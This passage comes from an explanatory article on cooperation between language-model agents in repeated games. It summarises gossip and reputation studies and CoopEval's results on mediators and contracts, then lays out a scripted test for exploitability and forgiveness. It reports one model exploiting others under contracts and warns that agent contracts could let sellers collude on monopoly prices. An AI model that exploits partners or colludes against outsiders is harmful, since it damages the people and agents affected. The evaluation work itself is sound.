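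The defector in this experiment never changed its behaviour, so the results don't show whether a group would forgive one that did. Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain cooperation if agents value the future enough (a discount factor of at least c/b). In their example of a strategy that works, agents donate only to recipients who have never defected, which is grim trigger applied by a whole community. If 1% of donations are wrongly reported as refusals, about 40% of honest agents will have a bad mark after 50 donations, and under this strategy they would never receive help again. The agents who refuse to help them could get bad marks too, unless the gossip includes their reason for refusing. Zhu and colleagues warn that reputation systems could lead to unfair ostracism. A tester could check for this by adding an agent that defects once and then always donates, and seeing whether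 the others start helping it again.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of rules, using six language models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Its scale runs from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates. The second column of results shows the average after a simulated process in which models that scored well became more common.

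| Rules | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with each partner's record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| New partners, with the records of their past partners too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection made the models that did badly under the rules rarer, so the remaining population handled the rules better. The rise after selection therefore doesn't mean any model learned to cooperate.

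Records of past behaviour worked much less well here than gossip did for Zhu and colleagues, and more detailed records seemed to work slightly worse. Models defected against 80% to 100% of the partners who had defected in the previous round, even though those partners might have been punishing someone else. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. The two studies used different games, models and continuation probabilities, but one likely reason for the different results is that gossip includes a judgement as well as a record. When Zhu and colleagues replaced messages with a 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents were told what the numbers meant.

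Mediators and contracts avoid grudges by making retaliation unnecessary in later rounds. A mediator can cooperate for both players if both delegate their decision to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player who tries to exploit the other by not delegating then gets the payoff for mutual defection in the same round, so no one has to remember the attempt. A contract can also penalize defection immediately, by requiring a payment. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting gains a player 1 point whatever the other does. If a lone defector must pay its partner slightly more than 1 point, cooperating is always better.

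Mediation requires a mediator whom every player trusts, and contracts require a way to enforce payments, either of which may not be available. Weaker models also struggled with both. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to hand over the decision even when the mediator's plan was sound. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. A score above 1 means that Gemini earned more than it would have under full cooperation, so it was gaining at others' expense, which a group average would hide.

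Tewolde and colleagues also warn that cooperation between agents can harm everyone else. A contract that stops two partners from cheating each other could also hold two sellers to a monopoly price.

### A worked acceptance test

A tester can check all three conditions with five scripted games, whichever method produced the agent. The thresholds below assume payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9. The tester freezes the agent, uses neutral labels and tells it there is a 90% chance of another round. Each game lasts 40 rounds, since later rounds would add less than 2% to a discounted total.

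A partner who always cooperates with a fair agent can expect 30 points. If any other behaviour earns a partner more than 30, the agent is exploitable.

| Partner | What the tester records | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | How often the agent defects | At most 1% of rounds |
| Defects once in round 6, then cooperates | pₖ, the share of games in which the agent defects k rounds later | 0.9p₁ + 0.81p₂ + … is at least 0.67, and the agent returns within 10 rounds |
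| Always defects | The partner's discounted total | At most 30 |
| Defects, cooperates until the agent has cooperated once, then defects again | The partner's discounted total | At most 30 |
| A copy of the agent, with one forced defection | Rounds until both cooperate again | At most 4 on average |

The 1% limit is a matter of judgement, and the others follow from the payoffs. A single defection gains the partner 2 points, and each later round in which the agent defects while the partner cooperates takes 3 points away. Retaliation therefore deters defection if its discounted amount is at least 2/3. The ten-round limit comes from the partner's choice after it has defected. If the partner keeps defecting, it earns 1 point a round, or 10 in total after discounting. If it cooperates and the agent forgives it after n rounds, it earns nothing for n rounds and then 3 a round, worth 30 × 0.9ⁿ. That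 is more than 10 only if n is 10 or less, so a longer grudge gives the partner no reason to return to cooperating.

The last limit comes from generous tit-for-tat, which takes about four rounds to recover when it forgives as often as it safely can. The standard rules would score as follows.

| Rule | Discounted retaliation | Returns? | Constant defector's total | Repeat offender's total | Rounds to recover |
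|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | Yes | 50 | 40.5 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.90 | Yes | 14 | 27.4 | Never |
| Generous tit-for-tat (25%) | 0.68 | Yes | 23 | 29.9 | 4 |
| Grim trigger | 9 | No | 14 | 5 | Never |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 9 | No | 31.1 | 5 | 2 |
| Forgiver | 0.90 | Yes | 31.1 | 27.4 | Never |

Only generous tit-for-tat passes every test, and it does so narrowly. If it forgave 40% of defections instead of 25%, two copies would recover sooner, in 2.5 rounds. A constant defector would earn 28.4 points against it, still within the limit, but the repeat offender would earn 31.6, which is over it. A tester who uses only a constant defector can therefore miss excessive forgiveness, because the partner who gains most from it is the one who apologises and then defects again.

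An agent close to a threshold needs to be tested over many games, because even after 100 games a measured retaliation rate of 75% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. The tester should also repeat the five games with different wording and different amounts of visible history, since both have changed models' behaviour in earlier experiments.

Scripts can reveal only the weaknesses their writer thought of. If the agent's choices depend only on the previous round, the tester can calculate the most profitable reply directly and check that it earns no more than 30. For an agent with a longer memory, the best available check is to train an opponent against it, as Piche and colleagues did. That took them about 12 hours per run against their own agent and 56 against GPT-OSS-120B. If the trained opponent earns more than 30, the agent is exploitable, but if it doesn't, it may not have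 trained for long enough.
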